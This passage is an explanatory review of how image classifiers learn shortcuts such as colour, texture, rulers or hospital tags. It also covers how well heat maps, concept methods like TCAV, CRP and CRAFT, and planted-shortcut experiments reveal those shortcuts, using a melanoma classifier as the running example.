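*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) illustrates the problem with coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training images, but this link no longer held in the test images. A simple CNN correctly classified about 100 per cent of the training images but only 23 per cent of the test images, where guessing would give about 10 per cent. Simple CNNs read ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, so memorisation is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

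The network labelled a test image of a zero as a nine when the zero was in the colour that nines had in training. The researchers made a heat map with Grad-CAM, a method that uses the gradients at a late layer to find the regions that raised the class score, and the map highlighted the zero itself. This would have satisfied a reviewer checking whether the network relied on the part of the image containing the digit, even though the label was wrong, probably because of the digit's colour.

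### Grey cubes and corrected heat maps

Stammer and colleagues then built a harder test, CLEVR-Hans, from computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes, two of which have a shortcut in the training images.

| Class | Rule | Shortcut in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
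| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

The validation images, which the researchers held back from training, have the same shortcuts as the training images. In the test images, the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be rubber or metal. A CNN's accuracy was 99.55 per cent on the validation images and 70.34 per cent on the test images. The grey cube caused nearly all of the drop, and the metal sphere did not seem to mislead the network. Both accuracies are averages over the three classes, so if the network made no mistakes on the other two classes, it classified only 11 per cent of the class 1 test images correctly.

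The researchers next tried to correct the CNN through its heat maps. They supplied a mask for every training image, with 1 on the objects that mattered to the class and 0 elsewhere, and trained the network to reduce

classification error + λ × Σ (mask − heat map)²

where the sum runs over the positions in the heat map and λ sets how much the heat map counts. The new heat maps marked the relevant objects much more clearly. Test accuracy, however, rose only from 70.34 to 70.77 per cent, which is about as much as it varied between training runs. The mask for class 1 covers the large cube and the large cylinder, and a network that checks whether the cube is grey is already looking at the cube. The correction gave it no reason to change.

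### Feedback on named properties

For comparison, Stammer and colleagues built a network in two parts. The first part turns the image into a table with a row for each object and columns for its shape, size, colour, material and position. The second part predicts the class from the table. An explanation of the second part can therefore score "grey" and "cube" separately, although both describe the same object. The score for a table entry is

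(value of the entry − baseline) × average gradient of the class output

with a baseline of zero, and with the average taken as the whole table rises from the baseline to its actual values.

This network also used the shortcuts, and its test accuracy was well below its validation accuracy. The researchers gave it the true class rules as feedback and trained it to make its explanations match them.

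| Network | Test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 | Test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 70.34% | 84.50% |
| CNN with corrected heat maps | 70.77% | 89.26% |
| Network with an object table | 81.71% | 90.97% |
| Network with an object table and feedback on properties | 91.31% | 94.96% |

On CLEVR-Hans3, feedback on properties removed about half of the errors, while correcting the heat maps removed almost none. But on CLEVR-Hans7, where four of the seven classes have shortcuts, correcting the heat maps removed nearly a third of the CNN's errors. This is probably because several rules in the larger set depend on which objects are present and where they are, such as three spheres in the left half of the picture. A mask can convey much more of a rule like that than of a correction like "the colour of the cube is irrelevant".

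Comparing the two kinds of network is less informative than comparing each one before and after feedback. The first part of the two-part network had already learned from scenes with labels for every object's properties, which the CNN never received, and the two-part network was 11 points ahead on CLEVR-Hans3 before any feedback. The feedback also differed, because the two-part network was given the true class rule, which is close to the answer. So the experiment doesn't show that a CNN would have improved by 10 points if someone could have told it about properties.

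Stammer and colleagues also tried much weaker feedback, a single rule that grey should never matter. They penalised the network whenever changing a "grey" entry would have changed the output. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 52.98 to 83.50 per cent, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.71 to 83.26 per cent. If the overall figure is the plain average of the three classes, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to about 83 per cent. The results varied a lot between runs.

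### Different reasoning, similar heat maps

The digits and cubes are hard cases for heat maps because the cue and the proper evidence are in the same place. Heat maps can also fail when the cues are in different places, as they did for the people who judged the caption networks. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar tested this with networks whose reasoning they knew.

The researchers used images that were 64 pixels square and could contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They chose seven labelling rules and trained a network on each. One rule used only the letter and another only the large box. A more complex rule used the large box if the small box was present, and the letter otherwise. The researchers tested each network on new images of every combination of objects, and it was almost always right, so they could be confident that it followed its rule. All seven rules give the label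 1 to an image with a B and both boxes, so the label alone can't show which rule a network follows, but a good heat map should.

They tested ten leading methods and measured what share of each heat map's total fell on the objects that the rule used, counting a share above one half as a success. When the rule depended on one object, most methods averaged above one half, although they did worse as more irrelevant objects appeared. When it depended on several, most averages fell below one half, and only one method succeeded on every combination of objects. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object whichever rule the network followed. In one example, the large box looked like the most important object even for a network that ignored it. Photographs of baseball stadiums in the background made the results worse.

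These simulations varied which objects a network used, but not which property of an object it used. Identifying the object is the easier problem for a heat map because the objects do not overlap. If a method can't show whether a network used a box or the letter beside it, there is little reason to expect it to show whether a network used a lesion's border or its colour.

### Concept relevance propagation

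Concept relevance propagation (CRP) is an attempt to show both where a network is looking and what it has found there. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the heat maps of the horse photographs. In that method, if unit j in one layer has a share Rⱼ of the class score, unit i in the layer below receives

share passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j's total, zⱼ.

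CRP interrupts this process at a chosen layer. Each filter in the layer produces a grid of numbers, called a channel. Suppose the class score is 10 and three channels have shares of 6, 3 and 1. The ordinary method sends all three shares back to the pixels together, which mixes them in one heat map. CRP keeps one share, sets the other two to zero, and sends back only the one it kept. Repeating this for each channel gives three heat maps, with totals of 6, 3 and 1, that add up to the ordinary one. Two of these maps can cover the same pixels, so CRP can separate two properties of one object.

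The next step is to find out what a channel responds to. CRP's companion method, relevance maximisation, searches a collection of images for those in which the channel received the largest share of the class score, and shows the parts that mattered. It replaces the older practice of picking the images that activated the channel most strongly, because a strongly active channel may add nothing to the class score or even lower it. In one network, several channels responded to buttons. For a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive shares and the one for keyboard layouts had a negative share.

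For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heat map mostly marked the head. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) divided the evidence among channels that its developers called "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes", and the dots on the plumage contributed most.

CRP's developers also ran a user study with two networks, only one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the picture. They showed 25 people explanations from CRP, and a further 25 people explanations from each of four heat-map methods. When the network did rely on the border, people who saw CRP said so 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.9 per cent for Grad-CAM, the best of the heat maps. When it did not, they were right 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 52.6 per cent. However, CRP was rated the least clear of the five methods. The result is encouraging, but the border lay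 outside the object and the participants knew what to look for, so the study tested whether people could identify the region a network used more than whether they could identify the property.

CRP's main limit is that a person still has to name each channel, and the developers describe their own names as subjective. If the top images for a channel all show dark lesions with jagged edges, "irregular border" and "dark pigment" fit equally well, so it remains unclear which property the channel detects. A name that fits one class may also mislead in another. One channel responded to watermark lettering in some ImageNet classes, where it was a shortcut, and to the whiskers of pumas, which were valid evidence. Someone has to change one property and leave the other alone to find out which one a channel or a network depends on.

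### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known experiment of this kind tested whether CNNs rely on texture or shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made 1,280 such images in 16 categories and showed them to people and to CNNs. One image had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50, a standard CNN, labelled it an Indian elephant with 64 per cent confidence. A heat map that marked the animal would have been consistent with either label, because the elephant skin fills the cat's outline.

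The researchers kept the trials in which the answer matched one of the two cues and calculated

shape score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

On preference for shape over texture, people scored 95.9 per cent, ResNet-50 scored 22.1 per cent, and the other three CNNs scored between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet that replaced each picture's texture with the style of a random painting, and its score rose to 81 per cent. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the original training images, in which texture was often enough to identify the object. A modified ResNet-50 that could combine evidence only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10 per cent of the repainted ones.

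Some later networks score much closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match to human perception on this measure at the time. It used a very large transformer, a design that compares patches from all over the image. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) listed a score of 99 per cent for Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, but only 60 per cent for a large transformer trained on images with captions. Size does not guarantee a high score. Among models that answer questions about pictures in words, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no clear relation between the score and the size of the language model.

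### What the shape score measures

A low score does not prove that CNNs ignore shape. Style transfer spreads the new texture over the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the picture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did. Wolff and colleagues raised the score of their captioned-image transformer just by blurring the test pictures, which left the same network with less fine texture to use.

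The score is also a ratio, which hides how well a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 per cent of shapes and 20 per cent of textures (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*). They built a new test with clearer images, and ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49, which means no preference. But the new test presents each cue in its pure form, so it measures what a network can recognise more than which cue decides the answer when both are present.

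In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one property at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture, and removed the colour. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN, and CLIP is a transformer trained on pictures with captions.

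| Change to the picture | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | ConvNeXtV2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.9% |
| Shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 64.7% | 75.8% |
| Texture smoothed | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| Colour removed | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The second conclusion is well supported because both versions of ResNet-50 were tested on the same altered pictures. The first is less certain because the tests removed more of the shape than of the texture. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling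 also adds artificial lines to the picture. When the researchers added only the lines of an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 7 per cent after a full shuffle.

The disagreement is partly about what "use" should mean. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a CNN to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. The CNN's answers on the conflict images moved strongly towards shape, but they describe this as a change of preference, since a network can prefer shape in a conflict and still rely on texture in ordinary pictures. They tested reliance on colour directly by measuring ImageNet accuracy in greyscale. An ordinary CNN's accuracy fell from 73.9 to 62.4 per cent, and theirs from 69.7 to 64.6 per cent.

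### Separating border from colour

There is some evidence that networks trained on skin lesions tend to rely on colour. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five medical image collections, including one of skin lesions. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the collections that had colour, while smoothing the texture made little difference to the skin-lesion network. Trivedi, Muppalla and Pathak (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, trained a network on photographs with masks that preserved the lesion's shape. It did no better than networks trained on images without clinically meaningful information, which suggests that it learned little from the outline alone. Neither result shows how much a network relies on the border when the whole lesion is visible.

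Reliance on colour is not automatically a fault here, because uneven colour is one of the ABCDE criteria. The shortcut in the running example is the overall darkness that comes from one clinic's camera. A team could test for it by making four versions of each photograph, with the border as it was or smoothed, and with the pigment as it was or lightened evenly, so that any unevenness remains. For one melanoma the logits might be:

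| | Original pigment | Lightened pigment |
|---|---|---|
| Original border | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Smoothed border | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Smoothing the border lowers the logit by 0.5, while lightening the pigment lowers it by 4. The network responds to borders, so it would pass a test for the intended concept, and its heat maps would mark the lesion in all four versions. It would still miss this melanoma if the patient went to a clinic with a different camera.

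The colour half of the test is more reliable. Lightening the pigment leaves the outline unchanged, and the team can choose a change no larger than the difference between two real cameras. Smoothing the border inevitably adds or removes some pigment, so the 0.5 may be partly an effect of colour.

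## Shortcuts that nobody thought to test for

A team can test whether the melanoma network relies on the darkness of images from one clinic's camera only if it already suspects the camera. Similarly, TCAV can't score rulers until someone collects example images of them, and an image editor removes only what the user chooses to remove. The unexplained share in ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, can only suggest that a concept is missing from the list. A network can therefore pass every test on a team's list and still fail the Exclusivity premise because of a shortcut that isn't on the list.

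### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. The researchers wanted to know whether explanations would reveal this to her.

Researchers planted shortcuts in three sets of images: X-rays of children's hands, which the networks sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then trained small CNNs and ResNet-50 networks on images with and without the shortcuts.

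The researchers verified which networks relied on a shortcut by measuring the spurious score, the share of other images that a network moves to the shortcut's class when the shortcut is added. They counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all of them. But the experiment covers only very strong reliance and almost none, so a method that detects very strong reliance might still miss a network that uses a tag only in doubtful cases.

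The study used three measures to compare explanations. The measure for known shortcuts compares the faulty network's explanation of an image containing the shortcut with an ideal explanation that marks only the shortcut. The measure for unknown shortcuts compares the faulty and sound networks' explanations of ordinary images, which are all that a reviewer who doesn't know about the shortcut might inspect. If the two explanations look alike, they won't reveal the shortcut to her. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' explanations of images that contain the shortcut. If those explanations look alike, a sound network can appear faulty.

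The visual similarity score for heat maps is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the range of scores across four heat-map methods on the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut (high is good) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown shortcut (high is bad) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

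The heat maps marked the tag but largely missed the blur. They also tended to mark the tag in sound networks that ignored it. The figures for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret, because two sound networks could also produce rather different maps. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a more general problem with these measures. In a toy example, artificial heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-shortcut measure, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps.

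### What the scores for ordinary concepts miss

For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues gave TCAV the planted shortcuts and six concepts that a radiologist would inspect, including the finger joints and the wrist. They tested whether the scores were distributed differently for faulty and sound networks. When the shortcut was among the concepts tested, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It did not wrongly flag any of the sound networks, which is an advantage over heat maps.

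When they looked only at the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound networks for any of the three shortcuts. A test that finds no significant difference does not prove that there is none, and six concepts are not many. But there is a simple reason to expect this result. Suppose that a₁ measures how irregular the border is and a₂ is 1 if there is a ruler and 0 otherwise. The melanoma logits of a sound and a faulty network might be

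z = 3a₁ − 1 (sound)

z = 3a₁ + 4a₂ − 1 (faulty)

A small step along a₁ raises the logits of both networks at the same rate, so borders get the same score in both. But a ruler alone makes the second network predict melanoma.

A network that can use rulers may learn to give borders less weight, as the falling scores in Tokas and colleagues' coloured-block experiment suggest. But a reviewer who has only one melanoma network, with a border score of 0.8, cannot tell that the score would have been 0.9 without the rulers.

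A user can also miss a shortcut that is on the list by testing it against the wrong class. In the hand X-rays, the tag indicated only one of the five growth stages. Adebayo and colleagues advise testing a suspected shortcut against the class it indicates. A user who doesn't know which class that is should test it against every class.

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) supports the finding that concept methods can detect a listed tag. The researchers pasted the letter U or Z onto pictures of cars and planes and trained three networks, varying how closely the letter matched the label. Several concept methods gave the letter more importance when the match was closer, as they should. Both letters were on the concept list, so the experiment did not test unknown shortcuts. The paper also treats an overly long list as a source of unreliable explanations, so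 listing every concept a team can think of may create another problem.

### Two hundred people and a faulty dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that identified dog breeds. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants saw heat maps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or no explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

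| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. Their median was 2, compared with 4 for warned participants who saw no explanation. Participants who saw heat maps did not reject the faulty network, even when they knew to look for a shortcut.

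The researchers conclude that none of the methods works for people who have had no warning. The ratings support a slightly weaker conclusion, because unwarned participants with heat maps or TCAV rated the faulty network one point below the sound one. But they still gave the faulty network a 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital that relied on such reviewers might well have bought it. Specialists with time to investigate might do better than these participants, of whom 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the subject.

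### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo and colleagues argue that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see in them. To show this, they replaced the human reviewer with a classifier.

They used images of simple computer-generated shapes and added a small square, a stripe or image-wide noise as a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a network that relied on the shortcut. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining networks, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The table gives the range over the three shortcuts for two collections of shapes.

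| Type of explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The classifier detected faulty networks from heat maps of 3dshapes images with at least 98 per cent accuracy, even when the image contained no shortcut and belonged to a class that the shortcut did not affect. The researchers could see no obvious sign of a shortcut in these maps. With concept explanations, accuracy on such images was only 56 to 65 per cent across the two collections. Any result above 50 per cent is surprising for these images, and the researchers suggest that a shortcut can change how a network extracts features from unrelated classes.

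This result doesn't overturn the earlier one. The classifier had learned from 140 networks, half of which relied on the shortcut it later had to detect. A team could train such a classifier for rulers only if it already suspected them. A better test of unknown shortcuts would be to train the classifier on squares and stripes and check whether it recognises networks that rely on noise. Instead of TCAV, the experiment used a method that reads concepts from a network's activations, which makes it closer to a probe. The experiment does show that much of the problem lies in how people read explanations, and better tools might help with that.

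### How much a pass proves

We can work out the effect of an incomplete list with made-up numbers. Suppose that 30 per cent of candidate melanoma networks use exactly one shortcut each, the rest use none, and 60 per cent of those shortcuts are on the team's list. The test catches 90 per cent of the networks with a listed shortcut. It passes 95 per cent of sound networks, and the same share of networks with an unlisted shortcut, because it doesn't check for those shortcuts.

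Out of 1,000 networks:

| Type of network | Number | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a listed shortcut | 180 | 18 |
| Uses an unlisted shortcut | 120 | 114 |
| Sound | 700 | 665 |
| All | 1,000 | 797 |

Of the 797 networks that pass, 18 + 114 = 132 use a shortcut, or about 17 per cent. Passing therefore lowers the probability that a network uses a shortcut from 30 per cent to 17 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from shortcuts missing from the list of tests, which account for 114 of the 132 networks.

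If c is the share of shortcuts on the list, Bayes' rule gives

P(shortcut | pass) = 0.3 × [0.1c + 0.95(1 − c)] / (0.3 × [0.1c + 0.95(1 − c)] + 0.7 × 0.95)

The next table varies c and adds a column for a test that catches every listed shortcut.

| Share of shortcuts on the list | Risk after a pass, if the test catches 90% of them | Risk after a pass, if it catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
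| 30% | 24% | 23% |
| 60% | 17% | 15% |
| 80% | 11% | 8% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% |
| 100% | 4% | 0% |

If the list covers 60 per cent of shortcuts, even a perfect test leaves a 15 per cent risk that a network that passes uses a shortcut. Extending the list to 80 per cent reduces this risk more than perfecting the test does. A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. Of the 203 networks that fail, 168 (83 per cent) use a shortcut.

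A team can estimate how often its test catches a listed shortcut by planting some, as Adebayo and colleagues did. It can't estimate c this way, because nobody can count shortcuts nobody has thought of. The source tag in the horse photographs went unnoticed for years, which is a reason not to be optimistic about c.

### When an unlisted shortcut matters

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studies what happens when researchers train a network to ignore some of its shortcuts but not others. The paper begins with an earlier result that no method can identify shortcuts from the training data alone, because two causal explanations can fit the same data but differ on which feature will stay reliable. Identifying a shortcut therefore requires other information, such as a dermatologist's knowledge that a ruler in a photo is not part of the skin.

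Not every unlisted shortcut is dangerous, however. In Alavi's simplified model, each feature adds a fixed amount to the evidence for the correct label, or subtracts it when the feature points the wrong way. The network is right in every combination of circumstances if

strength of the proper evidence > total strength of all remaining shortcuts

Suppose irregular borders contribute 3 to the score for the right answer, and two unlisted shortcuts have a strength of 1 each. If both shortcuts favor the wrong answer, the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the network still gives the right answer. A third misleading shortcut with a strength of 1.5 would lower the total to −0.5, making the network's answer wrong. The team therefore needs to find the strong shortcuts more than the weak ones, though many weak ones can add up.

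By the same arithmetic, a partial correction can harm some patients. Suppose borders contribute 2, rulers 2 and surgical ink 3, and ink is not on the list. For a melanoma with a ruler but no ink, the missing ink counts against melanoma, so the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the network correctly predicts melanoma. If the team discovers the reliance on rulers and removes it, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the network misses this melanoma. Alavi proves that, in this model, dealing with more shortcuts never lowers accuracy for the worst-affected group, but accuracy for other groups can fall. Deep networks trained on both artificial and real images showed the same pattern.

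Alavi also gives a formula for what a set of tests can guarantee. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, it is

error on edited images ≤ ordinary error + share of predictions that the edits change / (1 − share of faulty edits)

An edit is faulty if it altered the lesion itself but passed the quality check. If the ordinary error is 5 per cent, removing rulers changes 2 per cent of predictions, and one edit in ten is faulty, the bound is 5 + 2/0.9, or about 7.2 per cent. This assumes that the images with acceptable edits are typical of the rest. The bound applies only to the edits the team tested, so it doesn't cover errors from ink.

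### Extracting concepts from the activations

Automatic concept discovery tries to avoid the need for a list of concepts to test. It looks for recurring patterns in a network's activations, which people then name. An early method called ACE cuts images into segments and groups those with similar activations. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether its segmentation could isolate the shortcuts they had planted. It isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the images they tried and did not work for stripes or blur.

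*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) uses matrix factorisation instead. It first collects the images that the network assigns to a class, including those assigned wrongly, because the mistakes may reveal a bias. It then takes crops from these images, resizes them and runs them through the network up to a chosen layer. Averaging over positions gives one list of activations per crop, and these lists form the rows of a table A. A has no negative entries because the layer sets negative totals to zero.

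The method then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, such that

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, expressed as a direction in the layer's activation space. Each row of U records how much of each concept a crop contains. Suppose that the layer has three activations and the user asks for two concepts. The method might find the directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1):

| What the crop shows | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
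|---|---|---|---|
| A jagged edge | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Ruler marks | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | (2, 6, 3) | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 6, 3). The method takes only the activations as input and estimates both the directions and the amounts. A person then looks at the crops with the largest amounts of concept 2 and may recognise a ruler that nobody had thought to test for.

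Real activations never fit this exactly, so the method minimises the sum of the squared differences between A and UWᵀ. It also requires every entry in U and W to be zero or more, so concepts can add to each other but can't cancel each other out. Finding the best value of either matrix while the other is fixed is a standard problem, so the method alternates between the two until the fit stops improving. The result is a local optimum, and other solutions may fit the data just as well.

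To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and passes them through the rest of the network. A concept's importance is the share of the output's variance that it causes, including through interactions with other concepts. If concept 1 can change a logit by up to 4 and concept 2 by up to 2, and they act independently, their variances are in the ratio 16 to 4, so their importances are 80 and 20 per cent. Because this step intervenes on the concepts, it tests whether the network uses them.

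If a concept is hard to understand, the user can take the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer. This often splits the concept into clearer parts. CRAFT can also draw a separate heat map for each concept. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT traced the label to two concepts, which its developers identified as dirt and the ski trousers people often wear to clear snow.

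### What people can learn from discovered concepts

Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's answers. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for new images. In the first task, the network distinguished huskies from wolves and had a known bias. People with CRAFT's explanations averaged 94 per cent correct over three sessions, compared with 62 per cent for people without explanations and about 82 per cent for those with Grad-CAM, the best of the heat maps.

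This is better evidence for discovery than the dog-breed study is for TCAV, since nobody had to list the biased feature. But CRAFT's advantage depended on the task. When the network classified leaves, CRAFT was only slightly better than the best heat map. When it had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, no type of explanation helped, and people with CRAFT did about 13 per cent worse than people with no explanation.

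People have to recognise what the method has found, which can be difficult. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) developed HU-MCD, which uses a modern segmentation model to cut images into meaningful pieces. One concept it found for the ImageNet class "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. A list of frog features would omit this kind of shortcut.

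In a test of three concept-discovery methods, 41 people tried to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five discovered concepts, where guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. They succeeded 70 per cent of the time with HU-MCD, 43 per cent with ACE and 31 per cent with MCD, the method that HU-MCD extends. They said they could recognise 67, 46 and 50 per cent of the concepts respectively, so even with the best method they did not recognise a third of them. A shortcut could easily be among those, particularly one like a slight colour cast from a camera, which has no outline or obvious name.

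### Whether the concepts account for the output

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested whether discovered concepts explain what a network computes. Their measure, SURF, tries to rebuild each class's logit from the explanation alone:

estimated logit = importance of concept 1 × amount of concept 1 + importance of concept 2 × amount of concept 2 + …

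It then compares the estimates with the network's real outputs for every class. If the explanation were complete, they would agree.

The researchers first checked SURF by building a perfect explanation from the network's last layer, then replacing its importance scores with random ones, and finally making the concepts random as well. SURF gave no error for the perfect explanation and large errors for the other two. An older measure gave a perfect result even when the importance scores were random, because it never used them. With another measure, which trained a small network to rebuild the activations, the top class matched the original network's only 9 per cent of the time for the perfect explanation, but 98 per cent for the completely random one.

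They then applied SURF to seven discovery methods, allowing each five concepts per class. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 that classifies everyday objects. The probability error ranges from 0 to 1.

| Explanation | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
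| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Completely random explanation | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. The sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time, came closest. CRAFT's probability error was almost the same as a random explanation's. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily with more concepts, and their gains soon levelled off.

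The comparison is somewhat unfair to CRAFT, because its importance scores are shares of variance, which its developers did not design as multipliers for rebuilding a logit. It still identified the network's top class 90.6 per cent of the time. Kumar and Ahuja also point out that most of the methods find concepts using images of a single class, so they explain that class's score badly for images of other classes. This might affect a network with one melanoma logit less. But scale can't explain all of the error, because CRAFT's ranking of the classes also had almost no correlation with the network's own (0.068, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even the sparse autoencoder reached only 0.366.

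The study covers only the last layer, and a large error does not mean that the discovered concepts are wrong. If CRAFT finds a ruler in the melanoma network, the team should investigate it. The errors matter more when concept discovery finds nothing suspicious, because an explanation that leaves out much of the output can't show that the unexplained part is free of shortcuts.

### Adding names, and learning from mistakes

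*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the naming problem by choosing the names first. A language model generates 25 short descriptions for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. A second model, trained to match pictures with text, estimates where each description applies in the images. The method uses these estimates as the table U and only has to find W.

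On photographs of eye disease, removing the concepts the method rated most important affected predictions more than removing those CRAFT rated most important (0.954 against 0.850, where higher is better). Kumar and Ahuja distrust removal tests of this kind because the altered activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces. For finding unknown shortcuts, a bigger concern is that the method again depends on a list of concepts, this time suggested by a language model. The list can include background features, and for one sports photograph the method named a crowd. But the language model suggests concepts without examining the network, and its list may omit a shortcut the team also missed, such as one clinic's camera making pigment look dark.

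Alavi's method instead compares images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence with those it classifies correctly and confidently. One model describes both groups in words, and a language model generates a list of possible shortcuts from the differences. The method then edits each suspected feature and measures the change in the network's output, using similar but irrelevant edits as a control. Given a library of exact edits for the benchmark's known features, it selected the right ones. With edits from an image generator, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits.

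This approach works only if the network makes mistakes or is at least unsure about some images. If a ruler appears beside every melanoma in the team's photographs and beside no benign lesion, a network that relies on rulers will rarely be wrong or unsure about those photographs. The team would need photographs from a clinic that uses rulers differently to see mistakes that could expose the shortcut.

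## Whether correct focus predicts accuracy on new images

Suppose the melanoma network has passed every test so far. It uses irregular borders and doesn't rely on rulers, ink, the camera or any hidden shortcut. Its developers would probably expect it to do well at a new clinic, because melanomas have irregular borders there too. If the developers are right, networks with better focus should lose less accuracy when the images change, and researchers have tested this.

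### Training a network to ignore marked regions

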